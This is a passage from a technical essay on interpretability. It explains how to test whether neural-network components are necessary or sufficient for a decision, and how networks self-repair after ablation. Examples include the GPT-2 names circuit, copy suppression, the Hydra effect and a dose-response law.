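A component can be necessary for some decisions even when its average effect is much smaller than their margins. Suppose every refusal has a margin of 2, and a head adds 3 towards refusal for one refused applicant in ten and nothing for the rest. The head is necessary for a tenth of the refusals, but its average effect is only 0.3.

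A better summary for a whole portfolio is the share of decisions that flip. Statisticians have a related measure, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, adapt to regions of a model's input space. In its classical form it is

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y_1 = 1 \,\wedge\, Y_0 = 0),$$

the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause present and would not occur with it absent. A value of 0.9 is impressive for a portfolio, but the applicant who has complained may belong to the other tenth.

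A set of components may not be necessary even if it contains a necessary component. Suppose one component adds 3 to the chosen answer's margin over its rival, another subtracts 2, and everything else adds 0.5, for a total margin of 1.5. Removing the first component alone gives −1.5 and flips the decision. Removing both gives 0.5, so the decision stands. An auditor therefore has to state which set a claim is about, and cannot assume that a finding about one set holds for a larger or smaller one.

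### Sufficiency and minimal sets

A set of components is sufficient if restoring it while everything else stays removed recovers the decision. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein sequences, applies this test with zero ablation. It tests attention from two layers, then the same attention plus MLP layers, and finally a full minimal circuit.

Such a test can either restore the values that the chosen components had in the original run or let those components compute new values from whatever remains. *Through the Looking Glass* uses the second method, so each surviving component receives only the token's starting vector and the output of the other survivors. This makes the test harder to pass. Without the earlier head, the neuron that completed "Nobel Peace" would still pass the first test, because its original value already reflects that head's output,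 but it would fail the second.

A sufficient set of components is minimal if removing any part of it makes it insufficient. To find small sufficient sets, the procedure in *Through the Looking Glass* adds components until the prediction returns, then removes those that aren't needed. In one model, eight components out of 46,080 were enough. For some predictions, the procedure never succeeded, even with an average of 489 components. Removing components one at a time shows that each remaining component is needed within that set, but a different, smaller set could also be sufficient.

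Each of the eight components may not be necessary in the intact network. The set fails if any one of them is removed, but the test removes the other 46,072 components first, and some of those might do the same job when present. The test does show that the 46,072, taken together, are not necessary for this prediction under this replacement, since the prediction stays the same when all of them are removed.

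*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives parallel definitions for pixels. A sufficient set of pixels produces the original classification when the rest of the image is masked, and masking a necessary set changes the classification. A set that passes both tests is called complete. The paper's examples show that a sufficient set can stop producing the original class when more pixels are added, or can produce it with much lower confidence. A small patch of one photograph was enough to get the label "ladybug", the same as for the full picture, but adding a few more pixels from the photograph changed the label to "newt". For a picture of a washbasin, a sufficient patch gave the right class with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

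Under their definition, if a classifier gives its original answer even when everything is masked, the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one. The same would be true of every refusal by a lending model that outputs "deny" when all its components are switched off, so an auditor would learn nothing from looking for a bigger set. For such a model, it makes more sense to ask which components were necessary for an approval, or which ones stopped a refused applicant from being approved.

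### The auditor's argument

With these definitions, the reasoning from a ranked list to a finding can be written out:

1. The component has a high score, $s$.
2. The score equals the amount by which the margin would fall without the component.
3. That fall is larger than the margin, $m$.
4. So the network would have chosen another answer without the component, and the decision depended on it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is a matter of record. The third is easy to check, but people often skip it because "high" usually means high compared with other components. A component can have the highest score, say 0.8, when the margin is 2. In that case the score, even taken at face value, gives no reason to expect the decision to flip.

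The second premise fails. Let $D$ be the component's direct effect, measured as a fall in the margin, and $T$ its total effect. Ordinary ablation gives $T$. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that continue ordered sequences such as days and months, gives a practical method for measuring $D$, which subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the very end of the network and adds the replacement there.

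Define the repair $R$ as the part of the direct loss that later components make good, so that

$$T = D - R.$$

After the removal, the margin is $m - T = m - D + R$. The component is therefore necessary exactly when

$$D - R > m.$$

For A, the direct effect is 3 and the repair is 2, so the total effect is 1. This is less than the margin of 2, so A is not necessary for the decision. An auditor who used only the contribution score would compare 3 with the margin and wrongly conclude that A is necessary.

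A direct effect many times the margin is much better evidence that a component is necessary than one that barely exceeds it. The decision flips only if later components repair less than a fraction $1 - m/D$ of the loss. For A, that limit is one third, so repairing just over a third of the loss would have preserved the decision. A component with a direct effect of 10 on the same margin would be necessary unless the rest of the network repaired at least 80% of the loss.

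$R$ can also be negative when later components rely on an earlier component's output. The earlier component can then be necessary for the decision even if its contribution score is zero.

A gradient score is a straight-line estimate of $T$, so for gradient scores the second premise depends on that estimate being accurate. In A's case, the estimate did not account for any of the repair.

A value of $T$ measured by intervention is simple to compare with the margin. Nadaf's software for reward models makes this comparison by dividing each patching effect by the original difference in reward between the two answers. A result of 1 means that the patch removed the whole preference, so only components with a result above 1 reverse the model's choice.

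Li and Subramani found a case where frequent high scores did not mean that components were necessary. For each task, they collected the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. On Boolean logic problems, the same components often ranked that high, but removing them did little more damage than removing a matched random set.

### A patch that flips and an ablation that does not

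Khemais (2026) shows in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that a component can look decisive in one test and dispensable in another even when no component reacts to any other, so repair is not the only possible cause.

Suppose two attention heads each contribute 1 to a model's score for refusing an applicant, and the rest of the model contributes −0.5. For a second applicant, whom the model approves, each head contributes −2.

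| Run for the refused applicant | Head 1 | Head 2 | Margin for refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | stands |
| Either head set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | stands |
| Either head patched from the approved applicant | −2 | 1 | −1.5 | flips |
| Both heads set to zero | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | flips |

Zeroing a head removes the 1 it adds to this applicant's margin. Patching in its output for the other applicant changes the margin by 3, the difference between what it adds for the two applicants. In Khemais's terms, ablation measures a component's level and patching measures its contrast, and neither limits the other. He constructs pairs of inputs on which patching any one component flips the decision, but ablating any one component does not.

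Khemais points out that this pattern resembles self-repair, although nothing in his model repairs anything. An auditor who sees a large patching effect next to a small ablation effect should therefore not conclude that another component has compensated. An auditor who reports the patching result is telling the applicant that she would have been approved if one head had produced the evidence it produced for somebody else. That may be close to what she wants to know, but it is a different claim from saying that she would have been approved if the head had contributed nothing.

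### Two marksmen and a backup

Philosophers and lawyers encountered these problems long before researchers began ablating neural networks. The ordinary legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Necessity, as defined above, is the same test applied to components. Two kinds of case are difficult for this test.

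In a case of overdetermination, two marksmen fire at a prisoner at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In a case of pre-emption, one marksman fires while a backup stands ready to shoot if he doesn't. In both cases, the prisoner would have died even if the first marksman had held his fire, so by the but-for test the first marksman did not cause the death. Almost everybody would say that he did, at least in the pre-emption case.

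In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that neural networks produce both overdetermination and pre-emption, and that interpretability research misses causes as a result. The saturated output from earlier is overdetermined because each of the two components supplies enough evidence on its own. A and B are a case of pre-emption. Mueller also counts the backup heads and self-repair found in language models as pre-emption.

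Mueller expects pre-emption to be the easier pattern to detect, because ablating the first component would reveal it and further ablations would then reveal its backup. This works only if the backup compensates partially or the measure is continuous. Removing A lowers the margin from 2 to 1, so the auditor can detect A's effect. If B compensated for the whole loss, removing A would change nothing and the auditor would have no reason to look further.

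He also cautions that pure overdetermination, in which several components are active and any one would be enough, had not been demonstrated in a large language model when he wrote. Components that push the same way usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. This is a good reason to look at margins, but a component can affect the margin without being necessary for the decision. If two heads each add 1 to a margin of 1.5, removing either one leaves a margin of 0.5 and the same decision, so neither is necessary.

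#### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event, that treats the two cases differently. It works on a model made of variables and equations. The fact that the variables $X$ had the values $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

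- $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
- There is a set $W$ of other variables such that, with $W$ held at its actual values $w$, changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ would have prevented $\varphi$. In symbols, $[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. The definition also allows other variables to be held fixed, but only at their actual values.

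If the first of the two marksmen who fire together had not fired, the second marksman's shot would still have killed the prisoner. This is true whether the second marksman's action is held fixed or left alone, so the first marksman's shot is not an actual cause by itself. Changing both shots saves the prisoner, but changing only one does not, so the pair is the cause and each shot is part of it. Halpern reaches the same verdict about a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start.

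In the case with the backup, by contrast, the first marksman's shot is an actual cause by itself, even though the prisoner would have died without it. The backup did not fire, and if we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the first marksman had not fired either, the prisoner lives.

Under this definition, A is an actual cause in the toy network. B wrote 0 in the original run, and removing A with B frozen at 0 gives a margin of −1. This is the same calculation that gives A's direct effect. More generally, if a component's direct effect exceeds the margin, all the later components can be frozen to serve as the set $W$ that the definition requires. The auditor therefore established from the contribution score that A was an actual cause in Halpern's sense, but mistakenly reported this as necessity.

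#### What freezing costs

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to the freezing step. In its example, Suzy and Billy, who are both perfectly accurate, throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. The definition identifies her throw as the cause by considering a case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's stone still misses. But in the model Billy never misses an intact bottle, so the verdict rests on an event that the model rules out. The paper argues that a claim of pre-emption needs proof, such as evidence that Billy's stone did not in fact hit.

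The same complaint applies to a network with A removed and B frozen at 0, since B would never stay at 0 if A were removed. But the demand for proof is easier to meet for a network than in court, because an auditor can read B's output from the original run and see that it was 0, while a court may have to decide whose bullet arrived first from disputed evidence.

A worse problem comes from one of Halpern's examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. That seems wrong, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern concedes that the definition alone cannot handle this case and adds considerations about which situations are normal.

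Erasing heads have this structure. Freezing the later head, which does the erasing, makes the early head look decisive, but removing the early head without freezing the later one changes nothing. The definition and the contribution score are both wrong in this case because they ignore how the later head would respond.

The verdict can also depend on the auditor's choice of variables. In the forest fire example, Halpern adds variables for whether the fire started through lightning only, the match only or both. If "lightning only" and "match only" are held at their actual value of false, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause instead of part of one. In a network, the added variables might be later neurons that respond to one head, the other or both together. An auditor who scores only heads and one who also scores neurons could disagree about the same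 decision without either being wrong.

### The objection that nobody is to blame

A but-for test counts a component as a cause only if the decision would have been different without it, so it misses components that are redundant with each other. Suppose that two heads in a lending model both carry the applicant's postcode, and either is enough for a refusal. An auditor who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither caused the refusal, even though the applicant was refused because of where she lives. One objection is therefore that the but-for test is the wrong way to find causes.

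The objection is right about the test on single components. The usual reply is that the two heads are responsible as a set. Removing both flips the decision and removing either one alone does not, so together they form a minimal necessary set. The definition of necessity allows $S$ to have more than one member. The auditor erred by testing each head only on its own and then reporting that the postcode had played no part.

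Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility that gives each member of a group its own number. The degree is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes needed before changing that member would change the outcome. In an election won 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. In an election won 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. Each of the two postcode heads would get 1/2. The degrees need not add up to 1 and are not shares of the margin.

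A drawback of moving to sets is that there can be a great many of them. Halpern discusses a vote of 17 to 2. Reversing the result requires eight of the 17 majority voters to switch sides, and any eight will do, so there are 24,310 different minimal sets. A finding that "these eight were responsible" would therefore be correct but almost arbitrary.

Multiple causes are common in small models too. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) applied Halpern's definition to input features and computed all the minimal actual causes of individual predictions. They found more than one cause in 68.7% of their cases. They argue that an audit needs all of them, since reporting one cause can hide another. Each feature can be part of the candidate cause, frozen at its actual value, or left to follow its equation, so 28 features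 give up to $3^{28}$ combinations, about 23 trillion. Their algorithm avoids checking each combination separately by ruling out whole regions at once. A model with 1,024 attention heads would have roughly $10^{488}$ combinations.

Mueller accepts that testing every combination is infeasible and suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time. He recommends injecting activity into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Search can reveal backup components, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), where known backup heads ranked near the bottom in the intact network and near the top in the network without the heads they back up.

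Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the components that single ablations miss would not be random. This makes the omissions harder to accept, even in a quick audit. If postcode were one of the more redundantly encoded kinds, single ablations would miss it in case after case.

### Components that every decision needs

A component can also be necessary for a decision without explaining why the model made that decision rather than another. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one particular house burned down. Early layers in a language model are similar. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating them had large total effects, although their direct effects were close to zero. In terms of the margin condition, $D$ is about 0 and $R$ is strongly negative, because everything downstream depends on the output of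 these layers. Removing one of them may well flip a refusal, but it may just as easily flip an approval, and it may also damage the model's grammar.

The MLP layers that recurred in Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks may be components of this kind. They make up about 4% of the components scored in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of those selected for a task. In two Gemma models, one scoring method selected almost only MLP layers. When Li and Subramani scored individual neurons instead, removing the set selected for a task damaged that task far more than removing another task's set. The finding that a whole layer is necessary for a decision may therefore be true but uninformative, and checking whether the layer is also necessary for unrelated decisions can reveal this.

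Even a component that is necessary for only one decision can explain it poorly. For example, an early head might mistakenly write 4 towards the rival answer, a later head might cancel this by writing 4 towards the chosen answer, and the rest of the network might add 1 towards the chosen answer. The margin is then 1. Removing the later head lowers the margin to −3, so that head is necessary, and its contribution score of 4 may be the highest of any component. Removing the early head instead leaves the margin at 1, because the later head then has nothing to cancel. The later head only corrected a mistake, and the evidence for the chosen answer came from the rest of the network.

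The example also shows that dependence need not pass along a chain. The decision depends on the later head, and the later head's output depends on the early one, but the decision does not depend on the early head. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. She survives because she ducked, and she ducked because of the boulder, but nobody would say she survived because of the boulder. An auditor who traces a decision back link by link can end up at a component that made no difference to it.

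### What patching leaves open

Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, as researchers usually report it, establishes neither necessity nor uniqueness. In a typical experiment, researchers show that intervening on a set $S$ of components changes the model's behaviour on average over some prompts, then call $S$ "the mechanism". This evidence shows only that the intervention was enough to shift the output. Other pathways might produce the same behaviour, so the experiment doesn't establish that $S$ is the only mechanism. An average over prompts also doesn't show that $S$ is necessary, because necessity concerns a single input and depends on what else stays fixed.

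The gap seems common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this mostly to unsettled vocabulary, since verbs like "encodes" can suggest more than an experiment has shown.

Li and Subramani's results give little reason to expect that a task has a unique set of high-scoring components. Two scoring methods selected sets for the same task with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while a single method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An auditor's conclusion about "the mechanism" would have depended more on the choice of method than on the task.

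A network with fixed weights can run on the same input with and without a component, which tests whether the component was necessary for the decision. Joshi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe counterfactual claims about a single prompt as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, though this is true of people, who cannot be sent back to make the same decision again. Mueller, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier noted that being able to rerun a network makes counterfactuals easy to obtain. For a named head and a stated replacement, one additional run shows whether the decision changes. Claims about a concept, such as honesty or creditworthiness, are harder to test because nobody knows exactly which activity to remove.

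### When the inference holds

A high contribution score is enough to show that a component is necessary if the score exceeds the margin and nothing after the component can respond to its removal. The last MLP layer meets the second condition, apart from the final rescaling, which is harmless. Heads in the last layer nearly meet it, since in most models only that layer's MLP comes after them. Consistent with this, McGrath and colleagues found that very late layers have little effect beyond their direct one.

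For an earlier component, the auditor needs a limit on how much later components can compensate for its removal. If B can never write more than 2 and the decision's margin is 2, any earlier component with a direct effect above 4 is necessary whatever B does, provided that nothing else responds. Such limits are rarely available for real networks, and running one ablation takes less work than finding a limit. If the decision flips when the component is ablated and the rest of the network is free to respond, the component is necessary for that decision under that replacement, whatever its score.

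If the decision stays the same, the component is not necessary on its own under that replacement. It may still belong to a necessary set, but a single run can establish this only if the auditor already knows which other components to remove with it.

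## How networks compensate when a component is removed

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least four different things, and each calls for a different conclusion when an ablation does little damage. Two components may do the same job at the same time, so the decision survives the loss of either one without any change elsewhere in the network. A dormant backup, like B in the toy network, writes nothing until another component is removed. An opposing component, like the erasing head, normally counteracts a signal and does so less when the signal disappears. Normalisation can also enlarge whatever remains in the residual stream, without any component reacting.

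Backups, opposing components and normalisation all make the ablation effect smaller than the contribution score. An auditor who has only those two numbers cannot tell which of these mechanisms is responsible. Much of what researchers know about how the mechanisms differ comes from one small circuit.

### The names circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This names task is formally called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of sentences.

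The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified solve the task roughly by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John". Three heads called name movers, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output.

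Two more heads, in layers 10 and 11, attend to the right name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they make the model's prediction less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when the prediction is wrong.

To find the heads at the end of the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the network's output only along routes that avoid other heads. This measures something close to a direct effect, so it doesn't detect a head that writes nothing in the intact network.

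Every kind of head in the circuit seemed to have several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search in the damaged network, they found other heads that now wrote the right name, and they called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact network, four of these eight had resembled the name movers, two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first "John", and one had seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

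Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so training favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

### Copy suppression

The backups only partly explain why the margin fell so little. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which helps the correct answer, "war". When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

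The negative heads suppress names even when the network is intact. In the names task, the name movers promote "Mary" and the negative heads suppress it, though not enough to change the answer. When the name movers are removed, there is much less to suppress, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less. This restores part of the margin without any head taking over from the name movers.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the recovery came about in this way. They compared the direct contribution of each later head $c$ before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$) they removed the name movers. The head's share of the total repair is then

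$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads had a combined share of 39%. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which work differently:

| | Attention to a name while the name movers copy it | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | higher | lowers its logit |
| Backup heads | lower | raises its logit |

Removing the name movers shifts the attention of negative heads and backup heads in opposite directions, and both changes raise the margin. The two groups also respond to different signals. Negative heads depend partly on how strongly the residual stream already points towards the name's output vector. Deleting only the part of the name movers' output along that vector had little effect on most backup heads, so something else in the output must suppress them.

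### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair on factual prompts in a much larger model, with 32 layers, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to a single task in a small model. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

For each of 1,209 prompts, they measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the model's top answer at the final token. They then ablated one layer, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured all the contributions again. Ablating a layer can only affect the layers after it, so comparing the two sets of measurements shows where the compensation happens.

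Contribution scores were only weakly correlated with the damage from ablation, except in the late layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top answer's logit before the ablation, and they lowered it less afterward. Both responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

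The Hydra comparison, in which other layers take over the work of the one removed, fits some ablations better than others. Compensation tracked the lost effect most closely when layer 23 was ablated, with 92% of the variance explained, but nearly all of that compensation came from MLP layers whose opposing effect weakened. Attention layers that took over the lost work mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

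DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful even without dropout.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined whether the effect also occurs outside narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on text of the kind used in pretraining. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. This is the quantity $R$ in the condition for necessity, measured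 on one logit instead of the margin.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

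#### Repair by normalisation

Some repair involves no later component at all. With $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ again as the size of the final stream before and after the ablation, and all other components as they were, a logit $\ell$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A change of 2% in the size of the stream has made good more than half of the loss.

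Removing an attention head usually shrinks the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, resample ablation shrank the stream in about 91% of cases, mean ablation in 99% and zero ablation in all.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. The caution is warranted because they computed a percentage for each token and limited it to between 0 and 100. With negative values set to zero, percentages scattered evenly around zero would still have a positive average.

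As the formula for $m'$ showed, normalisation rescales the margin without changing its sign. It can make an ablation look less damaging, but it can't prevent the decision from flipping.

#### Neurons that relax

The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLP layers. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often account for much of that layer's repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Often such a neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

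The neurons that compensate for a removed component vary with the prompt. When one attention head in Pythia-160M was removed, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. An auditor therefore can't compile a list of compensating neurons once and reuse it for every decision.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively connect self-repair with the idea that the stream holds a draft answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. If an earlier head doesn't do its job, the error remains, and a later head that can do the same job can correct it. They support this by reporting that the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, and that they begin to do so in the names task when they receive the stream that normally reaches the name movers. "Backup" thus seems to describe a head's role on one set of sentences, and the same head may be a main component elsewhere. However,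 heads that do very basic jobs, such as recording the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu challenge the view that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that appear to compensate for an ablated component were already responding to it in the intact network, and that the ablation only makes this response visible. An ordinary ablation gives just one altered run to compare with the original, which isn't enough to tell whether a component switches on after the ablation or has been responding gradually all along.

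Their remedy is to change the first component in steps. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the component's values on them and $c$ the midpoint between the two. Any replacement value $v$ then has a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(c-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The lending head from the discussion of ablation methods wrote 6 for a high-income applicant and 4 for a low-income one, so its dose is simply $v - 5$:

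| What replaces the head's 6 | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 6 | +1 |
| The average over all applicants | 5 | 0 |
| The value for a low-income applicant | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

On this scale, zero ablation is a much stronger intervention than swapping in the low-income value. It puts the head far outside the states that either kind of applicant produces. Mean ablation can cause the same problem when a pair's two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. In GPT-2, mean ablation of one name mover fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of sentence pairs.

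#### The interventions and the affine law

Ahmad and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements as true or false, and the two statements in each pair differed in a single attribute. The researchers studied "directions", which are fixed vectors that the network writes in varying amounts, such as the output of one neuron. In each model, one or two neurons formed a core. Setting the core to its value for the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the average verdict margin.

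The experiment nests one intervention inside another. The first sets the core to a dose $\lambda$. With the core held there, the second replaces the activation of a later direction $r$ with its value on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution, $E_r(\lambda)$. A positive value means that the direction supports the verdict, and a negative one that it opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues propose an affine law, which means a straight line that need not pass through zero:

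$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes by routes other than the core (the final fits allow separate intercepts for true and false statements). The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, which help the verdict less as the core's signal gets stronger. Those with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on.

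One neuron in Qwen has a contribution to the verdict that varies with dose, with an intercept of about −1.8 and a slope of about −1.16. Its contribution is about −2.9 in the ordinary run, where the dose is +1, about −1.8 at a dose of 0, and about −0.6 at −1. A negative contribution counts against the verdict. A researcher who compared only the runs at +1 and 0 would see the contribution rise by about 1.2 and might call this compensation, although the neuron counts against the verdict in both.

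#### How many components follow it

Ahmad and colleagues used the fixed weights to select directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The median error was 9% of a direction's range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

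A second test used the names circuit in GPT-2, with the two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, the third name mover and the copy-suppression head in layer 10. The copy-suppression head's slope of −0.886 is about seven times the next largest.

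Two of the remaining three heads had slopes too close to zero to measure. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It responds to the core largely through the copy-suppression head, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers also set that head's dose. The count of seven depends somewhat on the analysis. Leaving the ordinary run out of the fit disqualifies two reachable heads, and using a different reference convention qualifies all ten.

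### Recruitment after removal or opposition all along

According to the older account, ablating a component recruits others that were contributing little or nothing, whereas the dose account says the ablation releases a response that was present from the start. The difference is easiest to settle for components that visibly oppose the answer before ablation, such as copy-suppression heads and the late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues measured. The evidence for this opposition was already strong, and the dose experiments also show that the opposition fades gradually as the signal weakens.

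The backup heads are harder to classify. McDougall and colleagues observed that these heads have no large negative effect in the ordinary run, but a head can have a negative slope without one. For example, a head with an intercept of 0.13 and a slope of −0.13 contributes nothing at a dose of +1 and 0.13 at a dose of 0. Ahmad and colleagues would say that the head's own support and its opposition to the core cancel in the ordinary run, but a dormant backup that was switched off in that run would produce the same numbers.

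A dose above +1 could help separate these readings. Strengthening the core should push a counterweight below zero, while a backup that is already off should stay at zero. The published doses only run from +1 down to −7.

The straightness test was meant to detect components that switch on, which should produce a bend, but it can miss them. If a component contributed nothing from a dose of +1 down to 0 and then rose steadily to 1 at a dose of −1, a line fitted to its values at the three main doses would miss the half doses by only 8% of the range and explain 89% of the variance there. That fit is about as good as the one for the real components. The component would also count as following the law, because for the 68 directions the researchers tested only whether the slope differed from zero.

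Ahmad and colleagues concede that their test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. They also report that adding a curved term to the fits over five doses reduced the misfit by only 3% to 9%, which would be surprising if sharp bends were common. The evidence on bends is therefore mixed, and they explicitly leave open the possibility that some components respond only after an ablation.

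The network's weights also don't establish whether the compensation comes from a dormant backup. The alignment between the core's output and a later direction's input predicted the ranking of the slopes by size fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This shows that the connection existed before the intervention, but a dormant backup would also need such a connection to detect that the other component is missing.

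For the names circuit, the two accounts may be partly compatible. The table of attention patterns indicates that the name movers suppress the backup heads in the ordinary run. This suppression is always present, as the dose account requires, but the backup heads start writing the name only after the ablation.

#### The two figures for normalisation

The papers disagree less about normalisation than they seem to, because their figures are shares of different quantities. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in a later component's contribution, whereas Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect.

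The interventions also differ in that deleting a component tends to shrink the stream, while swapping in a value for the opposite answer replaces one signal with another and doesn't necessarily shrink it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit doesn't carry over to deletion. The limit comes from three neurons in three models, with 50 statement pairs each, and the maximum occurred at a dose of −7. At a dose of −1, the largest share was 0.6%.

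#### Limits of the law

Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2, all the evidence for the law comes from one kind of true-or-false question, with the answer read at a single token. The mix of counterweights and relays reflects how the researchers selected the directions. The response usually levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the line does not reliably predict the effect of a zero ablation with a dose of −5.

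The fits also use averages over 478 to 598 statement pairs in each model, so a good fit doesn't show that the law can predict the repair in one disputed decision. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that much of the noise in earlier studies came from uncontrolled doses. Resample ablation, for instance, may draw a value near the original on one run and near its opposite on the next. Their explanation is plausible and would explain why one head seems well repaired on some tokens and badly on others, but they did not test it on the Pythia heads whose variation Rushing and Nanda measured.

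### Reading a small ablation effect

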